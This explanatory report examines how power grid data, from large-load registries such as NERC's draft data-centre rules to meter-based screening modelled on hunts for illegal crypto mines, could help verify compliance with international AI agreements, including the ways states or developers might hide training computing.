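# Sharing power grid data to verify an international AI agreement

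## What grid operators measure and what an AI agreement would need to know

Power grid data sharing is a proposed way to check whether states are keeping an international agreement on artificial intelligence. Grid operators already measure how much electricity their customers use, and the computing behind the most capable AI models uses a great deal. Under the proposal, a state would pass some of these measurements to a verifier, which could be an international body or the other party to the treaty. No published AI agreement includes such data sharing yet. The idea appears in a handful of policy papers from 2024 onwards, and most of the evidence on whether it could work comes from grid engineering and from treaties on other subjects.

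The proposed agreements would limit training, the long computation that turns raw data into a working model. A common design sets a compute threshold, a total number of arithmetic operations above which a training run needs a licence or is banned. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that only four name a threshold. The thresholds for outright bans range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference that greatly affects how much electricity a run at the threshold would use.

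Under any of these rules, a verifier has to find undeclared sites, meaning computing facilities that a state has not reported, and check that the work at declared sites is what the state described. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) names the matching violations as unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) instead separates declared from undeclared uses of computing, and counts secret work at a known data centre as undeclared, along with hidden facilities. The split by site is more useful for electricity data, because a verifier can examine a single load if it knows the address but has to search every customer's load if it doesn't.

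### How much electricity a training run needs

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity at a given moment, measured in watts. A large data centre draws many megawatts (MW), each a million watts. Energy is the total electricity used over a period, so a site that draws 10 MW all day uses 240 megawatt-hours (MWh).

A treaty cap on how fast a facility can compute is roughly a cap on the power it can draw, and a cap on the total operations in one training run is roughly a cap on the energy that run uses. Wasil and colleagues propose measuring the energy that reaches a site, estimating how much computing it could have supported, and checking whether the site is bigger than the rules allow. They add that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

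The usual unit of AI computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW, or 1 kW per chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW per chip. Both estimates are based on Nvidia's data sheet for its H100 server, and the difference is mostly rounding. Scher and Thiergart equate the power use of a 6 MW site of 5,000 chips with that of about 5,500 American homes, which would make 130 MW equivalent to roughly 120,000 homes.

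If each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its peak, a 10 MW site with 10,000 chips needs about 29 days and 7,000 MWh to reach 10²⁵ operations. The same site would pass a ban set at 10²⁴ in three days, and a 1 MW site would pass it in a month. At 10²⁷, the 10 MW site needs nearly eight years, and even the 130 MW site needs more than nine months. A verifier would therefore be looking for loads the size of a city under the loosest bans and the size of a large hospital under the strictest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and others, would start monitoring at 16 H100s. Those would draw about 20 kilowatts, as much as 18 American homes, which is too little for a grid operator to pick out.

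All of these figures shrink over time because newer chips do more computing per watt. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, work that takes 130 MW on H100s takes about 51 MW on chips two years newer and 32 MW on chips three years newer. Better training methods also reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability, by about threefold a year on the 2024 estimate they use. Together, these trends cut the power needed for a given ability almost fivefold a year, so a treaty limit set in megawatts would quickly go out of date. The verifier would need to know which chips a site holds, or else assume it uses the most efficient chips on sale at full capacity and treat the resulting estimate of its computing as an upper bound.

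These power savings are less of a problem for detecting a state that races openly, since Scher and Thiergart expect the largest data centres to keep needing large amounts of power. A state that is cheating can use the savings to keep its power draw low, or split the training run across sites. Their example is 20 sites of 5,000 chips, each drawing about 6 MW. Even if splitting the run made it 30% more expensive, they think a government determined to cheat could easily afford it.

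### The four kinds of grid data

The transmission network carries power in bulk at high voltage from power stations across a country, and the distribution network carries it at lower voltage from substations to homes, shops and factories. A transmission operator runs the high-voltage network, and local utilities usually run the rest. The largest data centres often connect directly to transmission, while a 1 MW site will almost always connect to a distribution line, so a verifier interested in both has to work with both kinds of organisation.

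These organisations take measurements so that they, or the companies that sell the electricity, can bill customers for energy, and so that generation and demand stay in balance from second to second. This produces four sources of data that a verifier might want.

| Source | What it records | Typical interval | Who usually holds it | Task it could serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-load registry | Very large electricity users, with their size, location and sometimes their purpose | Updated when a site connects or files a return | Energy regulator, ministry or transmission operator | Finding undeclared sites |
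| Interval data | Energy used per period, from a smart meter or a large customer's billing meter | 15 to 60 minutes | Local utility or electricity supplier | Finding undeclared sites; checking a declared site's total use |
| SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) | Power flows and voltages that a control room polls from substations | Every few seconds | Transmission operator; larger local utilities | Checking declared sites; noticing large unexplained loads |
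| Phasor measurement unit (PMU) | Size and phase angle of voltage and current, stamped with satellite time | Tens of times a second | Transmission operator | Checking declared sites |

A smart meter measures voltage and current directly at the customer's supply point. *Challenges in the Proper Metrological Verification of Smart Energy Meters* (2026) explains that utilities can use it to track both the flow of energy and the power quality, meaning how closely the supply keeps to its proper voltage and waveform. The same paper warns that faults are hard to detect among so many scattered meters, and that small recording errors repeat across the system. An error of a few per cent won't hide a 10 MW site, but it matters more if the verifier wants to convert the reading into a count of computing operations.

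The measurements in the table involve a trade-off between coverage and speed. Interval data can cover nearly every customer in a country with smart meters, but a 15-minute reading averages away anything quicker, including the roughly once-a-second rise and fall in power that a large training run can produce. Phasor measurement units (PMUs) are fast enough to record these swings, but operators install them only at selected substations, so most customers have none nearby.

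Both kinds of data are better evidence of how heavily a site is being used than of what it is computing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that large-scale power signatures reveal very little about the computation behind them, and that even detailed power data from equipment inside a data centre could not yet identify workloads reliably.

Scher and Thiergart propose a way around this at declared sites. An inspector gets temporary access to the code, confirms that the chips are doing something permitted, such as inference (running a finished model to answer requests), and records their power draw at the same time. Afterwards the inspector monitors only the power draw and checks that it stays close to this baseline. Without this initial inspection, they think many tests of this kind would be easy to fool, for instance by running training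 20% slower so that it resembles inference. The *Summary* (2026) of their work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with AI risk, keeps the idea of using sample workloads to show verifiers which patterns of power draw and network traffic are innocuous.

Baker and colleagues are less hopeful about sorting workloads by their power draw, and treat it only as a supplement. They would rather put trusted sensors inside the data centre, perhaps one for every AI chip, or one per server rack if the parties can accept larger error bars. The verifier would then check whether the declared work accounts for all the power used. A grid meter can support only a crude version of this check because it measures only the site's total draw, including cooling, at the point of interconnection, where the site joins the grid. It also misses power supplied behind the meter,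 such as from an on-site generator.

### Data a state takes and data a state gives

A verifier can get power readings in two ways. A rival government can collect them without asking, or the state that holds them can share them. The literature calls both "energy monitoring", which makes the papers seem to contradict each other more than they do.

Wasil and colleagues list energy monitoring among national technical means, an arms-control term for methods that a state can use without the other side's approval. They mean grid data that spies obtain, or devices that measure grid activity. Scher and Thiergart also list "power grid analysis" under national intelligence operations, alongside satellites and human sources. Koopmanschap and Barten say that power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation, which limits its use against an unwilling state. They are thinking of the utility's own consumption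 records, which nobody gets in complete and continuous form by stealth.

Data sharing, strictly speaking, requires consent. Compared with espionage, it has the advantage that the records cover every customer on the system and go back years. A verifier can also discuss them openly, whereas Wasil and colleagues point out that classified sources are a poor basis for argument in international forums. The major weakness is that the data comes from organisations under the authority of the state being verified. Intelligence is therefore still useful even where states share willingly. Harack and colleagues value unilateral methods because they make it harder for a state to get away with an incomplete declaration.

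States might not agree to hand over the data. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is somewhat optimistic, describing electricity data as "generally less sensitive than other intelligence sources" and so easier to share. Harack and colleagues regard the structure of a power grid as strategically valuable in itself. Both can be right, since one warehouse's monthly consumption reveals little about the network. But finding undeclared sites requires records on customers all over a country, and with enough of those the verifier could begin to map the network. Checking declared sites requires much less data.

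### Electricity in the existing proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, five of which include power monitoring as a way to find hidden computing. The five are the draft treaty; the papers by Wasil and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Harack and colleagues; and *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and others. Six of the eight include satellite surveillance and seven include on-site inspectors, so power monitoring is a fairly mainstream suggestion, though an undeveloped one.

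Wasil and colleagues discuss this method briefly, citing economists who compared China's energy consumption with its reported growth and took the gap as a sign that the growth figures were too high. This precedent supports using electricity data to check official claims, but it is weak evidence that the data could reveal a single data centre, because a national total can be informative even when the individual loads in it are not. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state might evade the method by masking a data centre's energy use or by placing the data centre at a power plant. They conclude that the method is plausible in theory but "unproven in practice", and that detailed consumption data would be hard to get. A state's consent to share its data would remove that last problem.

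Scher and Thiergart's brief entry covers off-grid generation as well as the grid. It notes that some aircraft carriers have reactors with an electrical output in the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might power a large covert site without using the public grid. Elsewhere they suggest a data centre registry, possibly with a 1 MW consumption threshold for registration. But they think verifiers should track AI chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding secret data centres, partly because the 6 MW site they describe in a training run split across sites is probably too small for power data to expose.

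Harack and colleagues spend about a page on electricity, and theirs is the only one of these treatments to consider how a state might share grid data without revealing the details of its grid. The inspected state would supply a declaration of its grid's layout, and the verifier would supply its own estimate, built from satellites and other unilateral sources. A secure computing facility that both sides trust would compare the two and release only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether the declaration leaves out a large load.

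They warn that a verifier could shape its inputs to learn more from the answers than the inspected state meant to reveal, such as the locations of all its major loads. The inspected state might also learn from the answers what the verifier already believes, and so how good the verifier's intelligence is.

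## Registries of large electricity users

The comparison that Harack and colleagues describe requires a state to declare something first, and the simplest thing to declare is a list of its largest electricity users. Regulators and grid operators in several countries already keep such lists or are drawing them up, usually to plan the network or enforce energy efficiency rules. A verifier could ask for a copy without anyone having to measure anything new. The copy's usefulness would depend on the minimum size at which a site is listed and on how much its owner has to disclose about it.

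The United States is the most detailed example. Its new rules single out data centres, and its grid authorities have started to ask what the computers in them are used for.

### The American rules, from draft to final ballot

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards that keep the high-voltage grid stable. They become binding on companies in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The standards apply to companies on NERC's register. Federal regulations require every "user, owner and operator" of the bulk power system to register, according to a briefing from Texas RE (2026), which oversees compliance with NERC's standards in Texas. In practice, NERC registers only companies that meet its own criteria, which left out data centres. *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (2026), a report from ESIG, an association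 of grid engineers, pointed out that no NERC standard applied to a 1,000 MW data centre, although one that size could affect the grid far more than a 20 MW wind farm.

On 1 April 2026 NERC proposed to register a new kind of company, the "Computational Load Entity". *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026), a summary by the law firm Climate Solutions Law, lists the criteria as a load of 20 MW or more, connected at 60 kilovolts (kV), with more than 1 MW of information technology (IT) equipment. The IT threshold is so low that a large factory with a modest server hall would have counted. *UII Update 511* (2026), from Uptime Institute, an advisory body for the data centre industry, cites an estimate that these criteria would capture 95% of grid-powered data centres.

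NERC began asking for information before registration. On 4 May it sent a Level 3 Alert, its most serious kind of notice, to the companies that plan and run the transmission network. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists "facility use" among the data planners should collect. Its examples are conventional computing and storage, AI training, inference and cryptocurrency mining, with percentages for sites that do several of these. NERC also wanted planners to review the grid's stability again when a site is repurposed for a significantly different application. Its example is a data warehouse or cryptocurrency mine that becomes an AI training facility, which is the change an AI verifier would most want to know about.

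The companies had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August, but NERC could not penalise them for ignoring the recommended actions. They reported only what they had done about each action, so the information about individual facilities stayed with the planners who collected it, if they collected it at all.

On 16 July, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file mandatory standards and the criteria for registering data centres by 31 December, and a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. NERC had already promised to file by the end of the year, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable could give, because data centres had caused or worsened several grid disturbances. Six days later, data centres dropped off the grid after a routine fault on one power line in Virginia, and the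 load on the regional system fell by almost 3,800 MW, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026), a consultancy's account of the rules.

On 19 August, NERC (2026) published a revised draft in response to comments. The revision split the single category into a Computational Load Owner and a Computational Load Operator, and raised the threshold to 50 MW and 100 kV. *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026), a presentation by an employee of the utility CenterPoint Energy, reports that NERC expects American data centres to draw about 79,500 MW by the end of 2027. It puts the share of that load covered by a 50 MW threshold at 86%, compared with 80% for a 75 MW threshold.

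The standards passed their final ballot in October and went to NERC's board (Patel 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). The threshold was still 50 MW at 100 kV (Walton 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). The rules still needed approval from the board and then from FERC, which had given NERC until 31 December to file them. Brinckman estimated in August that FERC would approve the rules in the first quarter of 2027. In December 2026 the American registry of data centres is therefore still a proposal, and no data centre has to register yet.

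### What an entry would contain

NERC registers companies, and the details of each site are in separate planning files. Under the August draft, the company that owns and maintains a site registers as its owner, and the company that runs it registers as its operator. A developer that trains a model on rented chips may be neither, so a verifier with only the register could learn who owns or runs some sites but might not learn who trains models there.

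The planning files, which the owner would supply to the local transmission planner, are much more useful. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a presentation from the operator of the Texas grid, lists their minimum contents. These include how the site's equipment reacts to a grid fault, the amount or percentage of IT equipment, and its "expected use(s) or behavior(s)". Because of the "or", an owner might be able to describe only how the load rises and falls, without disclosing that the site trains AI models. The alert's wording on facility use was clearer, but the alert isn't binding.

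Other items in the alert would help a verifier too. Planners should ask for the site's expected minimum and maximum draw in each season and its expansion schedule. The schedule would give notice of new capacity before the chips arrive. Planners should also ask how much of the load is IT equipment and how much is cooling and other uses. Using the Scher and Thiergart figure of 1.3 kW per chip, if a campus draws 100 MW and 80% of it goes to IT equipment, the verifier can estimate about 61,500 H100s instead of 77,000 for the full load.

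Owners would have to update the data at least every 13 months, and sooner after a "qualified change". Each regional planning body would write and publish its own definition of a qualified change, so a switch from mining to AI training might trigger an update in one region but not in another. Thirteen months is long enough for a 50 MW site full of H100s, running at the 40% of peak speed assumed earlier, to complete about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The same site could pass 10²⁵ operations in just over a week.

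Planners check the parts of the entry that matter to them. They study how a new site would affect the grid, and the owner must document that its electrical model matches the installed equipment. The alert also recommends testing a new site at full load, where possible, with the computers installed and running. This would give a verifier a measurement of the site's peak draw. Nobody in this process is assigned to inspect the servers and confirm the site's stated use. Planners have a reason to care about the stated use, though, because training, inference and mining load the grid differently, and a false description can make their forecasts wrong.

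Few organizations have access to the data. According to Meier's summary of the draft, grid operators pass operational data to the other grid bodies that need it. NERC protects confidential information under its rules of procedure, and its report to FERC on the May alert combines all the responses and does not name companies. No foreign or international body is among the recipients, and the laws that keep grid data secret would make it hard to add one.

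### Reporting in Europe, China and elsewhere

The European Union has a much lower threshold. Under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 Commission regulation, data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT equipment report their location, owner, IT capacity, energy use and water use to a European database every year. A 500 kW site could power about 385 H100s, which would take about 75 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the strictest proposed ban. The regulation sorts data centres by business arrangement, such as whether a company runs the site for itself or rents out space, and has no category for AI training. The Commission and national governments publish totals but keep individual entries confidential. The directive exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection.

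China's Energy Conservation Law requires large energy users in any sector to file an annual report with the government department in charge of energy saving, which reviews it and can investigate on site where efficiency is poor. The basic threshold is 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year, and authorities can also designate organisations that use more than 5,000. At the standard Chinese conversion of 0.1229 kg of coal equivalent per kilowatt-hour, the basic threshold equals about 81,000 MWh a year, or a constant draw of about 9 MW. A data centre would file the same kind of report as a cement works, and the report would not cover the purpose of its computing.

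| Scheme | Threshold | What the owner reports | Who sees individual entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC (fields from the August 2026 draft) | 50 MW, connected at 100 kV or more | Share of IT equipment; expected use or behaviour; response to grid faults | Grid planners and operators, with NERC's confidentiality rules covering what reaches NERC |
| European Union | 0.5 MW of installed IT equipment | Location, owner, IT capacity, yearly energy and water use | The Commission and national authorities; the public sees totals |
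| China, Energy Conservation Law | 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year, about 9 MW on average | Yearly energy use, efficiency, progress on saving targets | The government department in charge of energy saving |

Regions within the United States also have their own thresholds. Texas has used 75 MW, at any voltage, since 2025, and Brinckman notes that it does not distinguish between industrial and computational loads. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has proposed to treat anything above 50 MW as a large load and to call it computational if it includes at least 25 MW of IT demand, according to Howland (2026), in *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*. A 60 MW factory with 20 MW of servers would therefore be a large load but not a computational one. NERC's April draft would have covered this factory, but the August draft probably would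 not, since it covers only sites that "primarily" contain IT equipment.

These differences come from the schemes' purposes. NERC wants to know about loads that can disrupt the grid, and a 10 MW site rarely can. The European and Chinese rules aim to save energy, so they cover smaller sites, but that purpose doesn't require recording whether a site trains AI models. An AI agreement needs both low thresholds and a statement of what each site uses its electricity for, and none of these schemes has both. Scher and Thiergart's suggested registry would start at 1 MW, compared with 50 MW in NERC's proposal.

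### Splitting a 200 MW campus

A developer that needs 200 MW could try to stay off NERC's register by building five 40 MW halls, each with its own grid connection. Under the April draft this would fail, because each hall draws twice the 20 MW threshold. Under the August draft each hall falls below the 50 MW threshold, so the result depends on whether NERC adds the halls together.

A campus on one plot should count as a single site under the draft's 50 MW test, even if it has several power lines and meters. Brinckman reproduces the draft wording, which defines a site as "one or more buildings, structures, or installations at a single location" and counts its total connected load "from one or more points of connection". NERC had already taken this approach in its 2025 alert on large loads, whose definition includes several facilities at a single site behind more than one point of interconnection.

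The developer could still try to avoid registration. It can build the halls a few kilometres apart and argue that they are five locations, since neither definition gives a distance at which one location becomes two. It can set up a separate company for each hall and argue that "one or more buildings" allows a single building with its own owner to count as a site. Or it can supply the halls at a lower voltage. A 40 MW hall supplied at 69 kV, a common voltage on American regional lines, needs only about 335 amps and would appear to fall outside the 100 kV rule.

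The register would then miss a great deal of computing. Each 40 MW hall holds about 31,000 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁵ operations in nine days and 10²⁶ in about three months. If the developer links all five halls for one training run, they would reach 10²⁶ in 19 days, or 24 if splitting the run adds 30% to the computing required. On the efficiency trend from the previous section, a single hall with chips three years newer could reach 10²⁶ in about 23 days.

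Each hall would exceed the Chinese and European thresholds on its own. At full load, it would use about 350,000 MWh a year, or 43,000 tonnes of coal equivalent, more than four times the Chinese threshold.

NERC has a sensible reason to add up loads by location, since one fault can cause neighbouring data centres to drop off the grid together. But location is the wrong test for an AI agreement, because one developer can train a single model in data halls in five different states. A treaty registry would do better to add up the loads at all the sites that one organisation owns or rents, wherever they are. That would require ownership records and rental contracts as well as grid data. Companies would probably resist it, given that NERC's far narrower proposal ended up with a threshold two and a half times as high as the original.

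### What a verifier could do with the list

With a copy of the registry and the planning files behind it, a verifier would have a list of declared sites, with each one's size and perhaps its stated use. The list would be short enough to examine in full. By Brinckman's figures, data centres above NERC's threshold will draw about 68,200 MW at the end of 2027. Each is at least 50 MW, so there would be at most about 1,360. Inspectors could visit a sample and rank the rest by concern, starting with sites that declare AI training or have recently changed their use.

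Each entry is only the owner's claim, so a verifier would have to check it against meter records, satellite images or a site visit. But a false claim is more useful to a verifier than no claim. If a site listed as a cryptocurrency mine turns out to hold AI chips, the state has to explain a specific false statement. An 80 MW load that appears in satellite images but not in the registry is also more suspicious than it would be if no registry existed.

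A registry works best against a company that hides something from its own government. The company would risk penalties at home once FERC approves the standards, and the grid planner would have no motive to help it. A government running a covert project, however, can order the planner to leave the project out.

The remaining gaps are large. By Brinckman's figures, about 11,300 MW of American data centre load falls below NERC's size or voltage threshold, and a tenth of that could power more than 850,000 H100s. Sites that generate all their own power also fall outside NERC's definition, which requires a connection to the bulk power system. Military data centres are harder still to cover, because they are where a state is most likely to hide a forbidden project and has the best excuse for secrecy. Europe exempts defence sites even from rules that concern only energy efficiency, which shows how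 readily governments leave them out. An AI agreement could ask states to list only the size and region of military data centres, but the verifier would then need another way to find out what they were doing.

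## Finding undeclared computing in electricity meter records

A registry lists only the sites whose owners register them. To look for the others, a verifier could search the electricity records of a country's large customers for those that use power the way a computing site does. Chips used for training run around the clock, so unlike offices, shops and most factories, the building that holds them draws nearly as much power at 3 a.m. on a Sunday as at noon on a Tuesday.

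### From a year of readings to a list of suspects

The verifier starts with a year of meter data for each customer, which is 35,040 readings at 15-minute intervals. Excluding customers whose peak demand is below a threshold, such as 1 MW, rules out every household and nearly every shop, along with most of the concern about household privacy. The verifier then has to remove faulty readings, because anomalous data can bias the models that group customers, according to *Review of Smart Meter Data Analytics* (2018).

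The main measure is the load factor, which compares a customer's average demand with its peak:

Load factor = (energy used in the year ÷ 8,760 hours) ÷ highest demand in any interval

A customer that ran at full power all year would score 1. The other measure is day-night variation. A simple version divides average demand between midnight and 5 a.m. by average demand between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. on working days. The table gives invented but plausible figures for three customers, each with a peak of 10 MW.

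| | Office campus | Small metal smelter | Computing site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of use | About 7.5 MW from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, 2.5 MW otherwise | 9.7 MW all year, apart from 15 days of repairs at 3 MW | About 9 MW for 7,500 hours of training, 5 MW for the 1,260 hours between runs |
| Energy in the year | 34,900 MWh | 82,600 MWh | 73,800 MWh |
| Average demand | 4.0 MW | 9.4 MW | 8.4 MW |
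| Load factor | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Night demand ÷ day demand | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Both measures easily distinguish the office from the smelter and the computing site, but they do little to distinguish those two from each other. The computing site scores lower here because it idles between runs and draws about 9 MW while training, below its 10 MW peak, but a smelter with a longer repair shutdown could score the same.

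The last step is therefore to compare each load with the customer's stated business, which utilities often record when they set the tariff. The verifier would flag a "warehouse" with a load factor of 0.84, but a load factor of 0.94 is expected for a smelter. A hidden cluster whose owner has told the utility that it is a smelter will therefore pass unless someone checks whether the site produces metal.

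Utilities know each customer's contracted capacity, but using it in place of the measured peak to calculate the load factor can make a data centre's load look less steady than it is. Malaysian data centres were drawing 1,374 MW in August 2026 against 2,346 MW contracted, according to The Star's *Data centres using just 58.5% of contracted power, says Fadillah* (2026). Dividing by the contracted figure would give them a load factor of at most 0.59, closer to the office than to the smelter. The measured peak can also mislead if a site is still filling up. A cluster that grows steadily from nothing to 10 MW over the year has a yearly load factor of 0.5, although its load is flat on any given day. Calculating the load factor separately for each day avoids this problem.

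Researchers already group electricity customers by how their power use varies over time for other reasons. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in the Chinese paper *基于大数据的用户负荷特性分析系统的研究与应用*, used k-means clustering to group similar load curves from industries such as oil extraction and smelting.

The search for hidden computing most closely resembles the search for indoor cannabis growers, who use a lot of electricity on a regular schedule. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *基于居民用户用电行为分析的室内大麻种植检测*, tried to distinguish growers from ordinary homes. Their method looks at how a customer's power use is distributed between slow and fast rhythms, and uses relative entropy to measure how far that distribution is from a normal household's. Relative entropy is Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of the two loads at each rhythm, and it is zero when the distributions match.

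On Irish household records, the method could recognise ordinary homes and rule them out. But the cannabis data came from a laboratory simulation, so the test is better evidence about false alarms than about catching real growers. Finding undeclared computing is also harder, because many legitimate sites use electricity much as a 10 MW computing site does, while few homes use it like one full of grow lamps.

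### How many innocent loads look the same

Koopmanschap and Barten analyzed the problem at four sizes. The ratings in the table assume that nobody is trying to hide the site, and the last column uses the same 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip per second as the earlier calculations.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Constant draw | Loads it resembles | Does power monitoring find it? | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
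|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | The biggest data centres, cryptocurrency mines and smelters | Yes | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide; chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and universities | Partly | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres worldwide; hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges | Partly | 9.5 months |
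| 100 | 0.1 MW | Millions of mid-size businesses in the United States alone | No | 8 years |

The data centre counts come from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who had only 70% confidence in their range of 335 to 1,325. They thought the range was probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese facilities. It also predates much of the AI building boom, so the true number is almost certainly higher by now.

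Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest facilities to distinguish from AI clusters in meter records. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American mining sites with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW. That averages 75 MW each, as much as 75,000 H100-equivalents would draw, and the largest are up to 500 MW. Mines also run computers day and night, so the operator of a hidden AI cluster could claim it was a mine, and the meter readings would be consistent with that. Someone has to go inside and check which chips are installed.

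### Five hidden clusters among a thousand flat loads

Suppose a country has 1,000 customers with large, flat loads, and 5 of them are hidden AI clusters. A test that combines load shape with each customer's stated business catches 95% of the hidden clusters and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent customers.

On average, the test flags 4.75 of the 5 hidden clusters and 49.75 (5%) of the other 995 sites. The verifier ends up with a list of about 55 sites, and each has only a one in eleven chance of being a hidden cluster. The chance is low even though the test is right 95% of the time, because the other sites outnumber the hidden clusters by 199 to 1.

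The error rates and the number of hidden clusters here are assumptions, though the number of untraceable chips roughly limits how many clusters there could be. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips may have no traceable owner. Five clusters of 10,000 chips would use 5% of those. If all the untraceable chips were in this one country, in 100 clusters, the same test would flag 140 sites, and about two thirds of them would contain hidden clusters.

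A hit rate of one in eleven is tolerable as long as nobody treats a flag as an accusation. Fifty-five sites are few enough to check one at a time, and paperwork would clear many of them without a visit. A smelter can show ore deliveries and metal sales, and a hospital can show that it treats patients. Utilities accept hit rates that aren't much better. The Indian utility Adani Electricity carried out 36,720 raids against electricity theft in the 2025-26 financial year and booked 5,897 cases, or about one for every six raids, according to TND India. The company had local knowledge and full access to its own records.

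The method gets much worse as the sites get smaller. If the 5 clusters draw 1 MW each and sit among 30,000 flat loads, the same test flags about 1,500 sites, and only one in 317 is a cluster. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% would wrongly flag about 300 sites.

A second test would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would cut the list of 55 to about 7, of which 4 or 5 would be real, though the chance of missing any given cluster would roughly double to 10%. But independence is hard to get. Satellite infrared images show heat from the same electricity that the meter records, so if the meter test wrongly flags a cryptocurrency mine, the infrared test probably would too. Building permits, staff lists and chip sales records are better second tests because they don't depend on the site's power use.

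A verifier that finds nothing can also conclude less when the test's mistakes are correlated. If the test missed clusters independently, the chance of missing all 5 would be less than one in a million. But a government could put all 5 behind the meters of real smelters, and the test would then miss all of them.

### What utilities have found when they looked for miners

Illegal cryptocurrency mining is the closest thing to a field trial of finding undeclared computing in meter records. Miners run computers day and night, often in buildings meant for other uses, and try to hide this from the utility.

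Malaysia has the best-documented search for undeclared computing. Its national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), identified 13,827 premises that used electricity illegally between 2020 and August 2025, mostly for cryptocurrency mining, and lost RM4.57 billion (about $1.1 billion) as a result, according to The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining* (2025). TNB keeps a database of suspect owners and tenants to guide its inspections, and has started putting meters on the transformers that feed each neighbourhood.

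According to an article reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, TNB uses the transformer meters to compare the power entering a neighbourhood with the total on the customers' meters. A shortfall suggests that somebody is bypassing a meter. If the transformer supplies 500 kWh in an hour, the customers' meters add up to 410, and ordinary losses account for 15, then 75 kWh is missing. At the 3.3 kW per machine implied by Iranian figures, this is enough to run 22 mining machines. TNB then flies thermal drones over the suspect streets at night and sends teams with handheld sensors to find the building.

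The illegal mining sites are tiny by AI standards. *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports that Malaysian authorities seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026. That is about 25 machines, or roughly 80 kW, per raid. The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that police in Johor took 71 machines from four premises in July 2026, after about a month of mining.

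On Koopmanschap and Barten's scale, an 80 kW load is too small for power monitoring to find, but Malaysia has found thousands of cryptocurrency mines of about that size because the miners were stealing electricity. TNB uses transformer meters to detect missing electricity, which is much rarer than a flat load. This is harder where theft is common. *EnThM* (2026), a paper on theft detection, cites an estimate that illegal use can reach 30% in developing countries. With that much electricity missing, a gap the size of one mine would be hard to notice.

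Complaints and tip-offs also helped utilities find illegal mining. TNB received about 1,699 complaints about mining between 2020 and 2024, when it averaged 2,303 mining-related thefts a year, according to Digital Money Box's *Power Thefts from Illegal Crypto Mining Jumped 300% in 6 Years*. If each complaint had led to a separate case, complaints would account for about 15% of these thefts. In the Malaysian state of Sarawak, which has its own utility, tip-offs led to the discovery of more than 150 mining servers at three premises, wired directly to the supply lines through the ceiling, the Sarawak Tribune reports.

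Miners also try to avoid detection by moving between empty shops and deserted houses and fitting heat shields against drones, according to The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025). The same article describes mining rigs that moved into a half-empty shopping mall in early 2022 and left by early 2025, only after a TikTok video of them went viral. Mining is legal in Malaysia for those who pay for their power, so the mall's miners may not have been stealing electricity. But a flat load in a half-empty mall is the kind of mismatch that a verifier's test should flag.

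Iran gives a better idea of how much a search can miss. By February 2025 its power company, Tavanir, had confiscated more than 240,000 illegal machines, which used about 800 MW. Estimates suggested that three times as many were still running, according to IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (2025). If so, Iran had found only about a quarter of them after years of trying. Tavanir has some reason to exaggerate the number still running, since illegal miners are a convenient explanation for blackouts. Still, the authorities evidently don't think that meters are enough, because they were offering rewards for tips, as Combs (2026) reports in *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn*. Prime's *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (2026) reports that Iranian MPs passed amendments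 against unlicensed mining in December.

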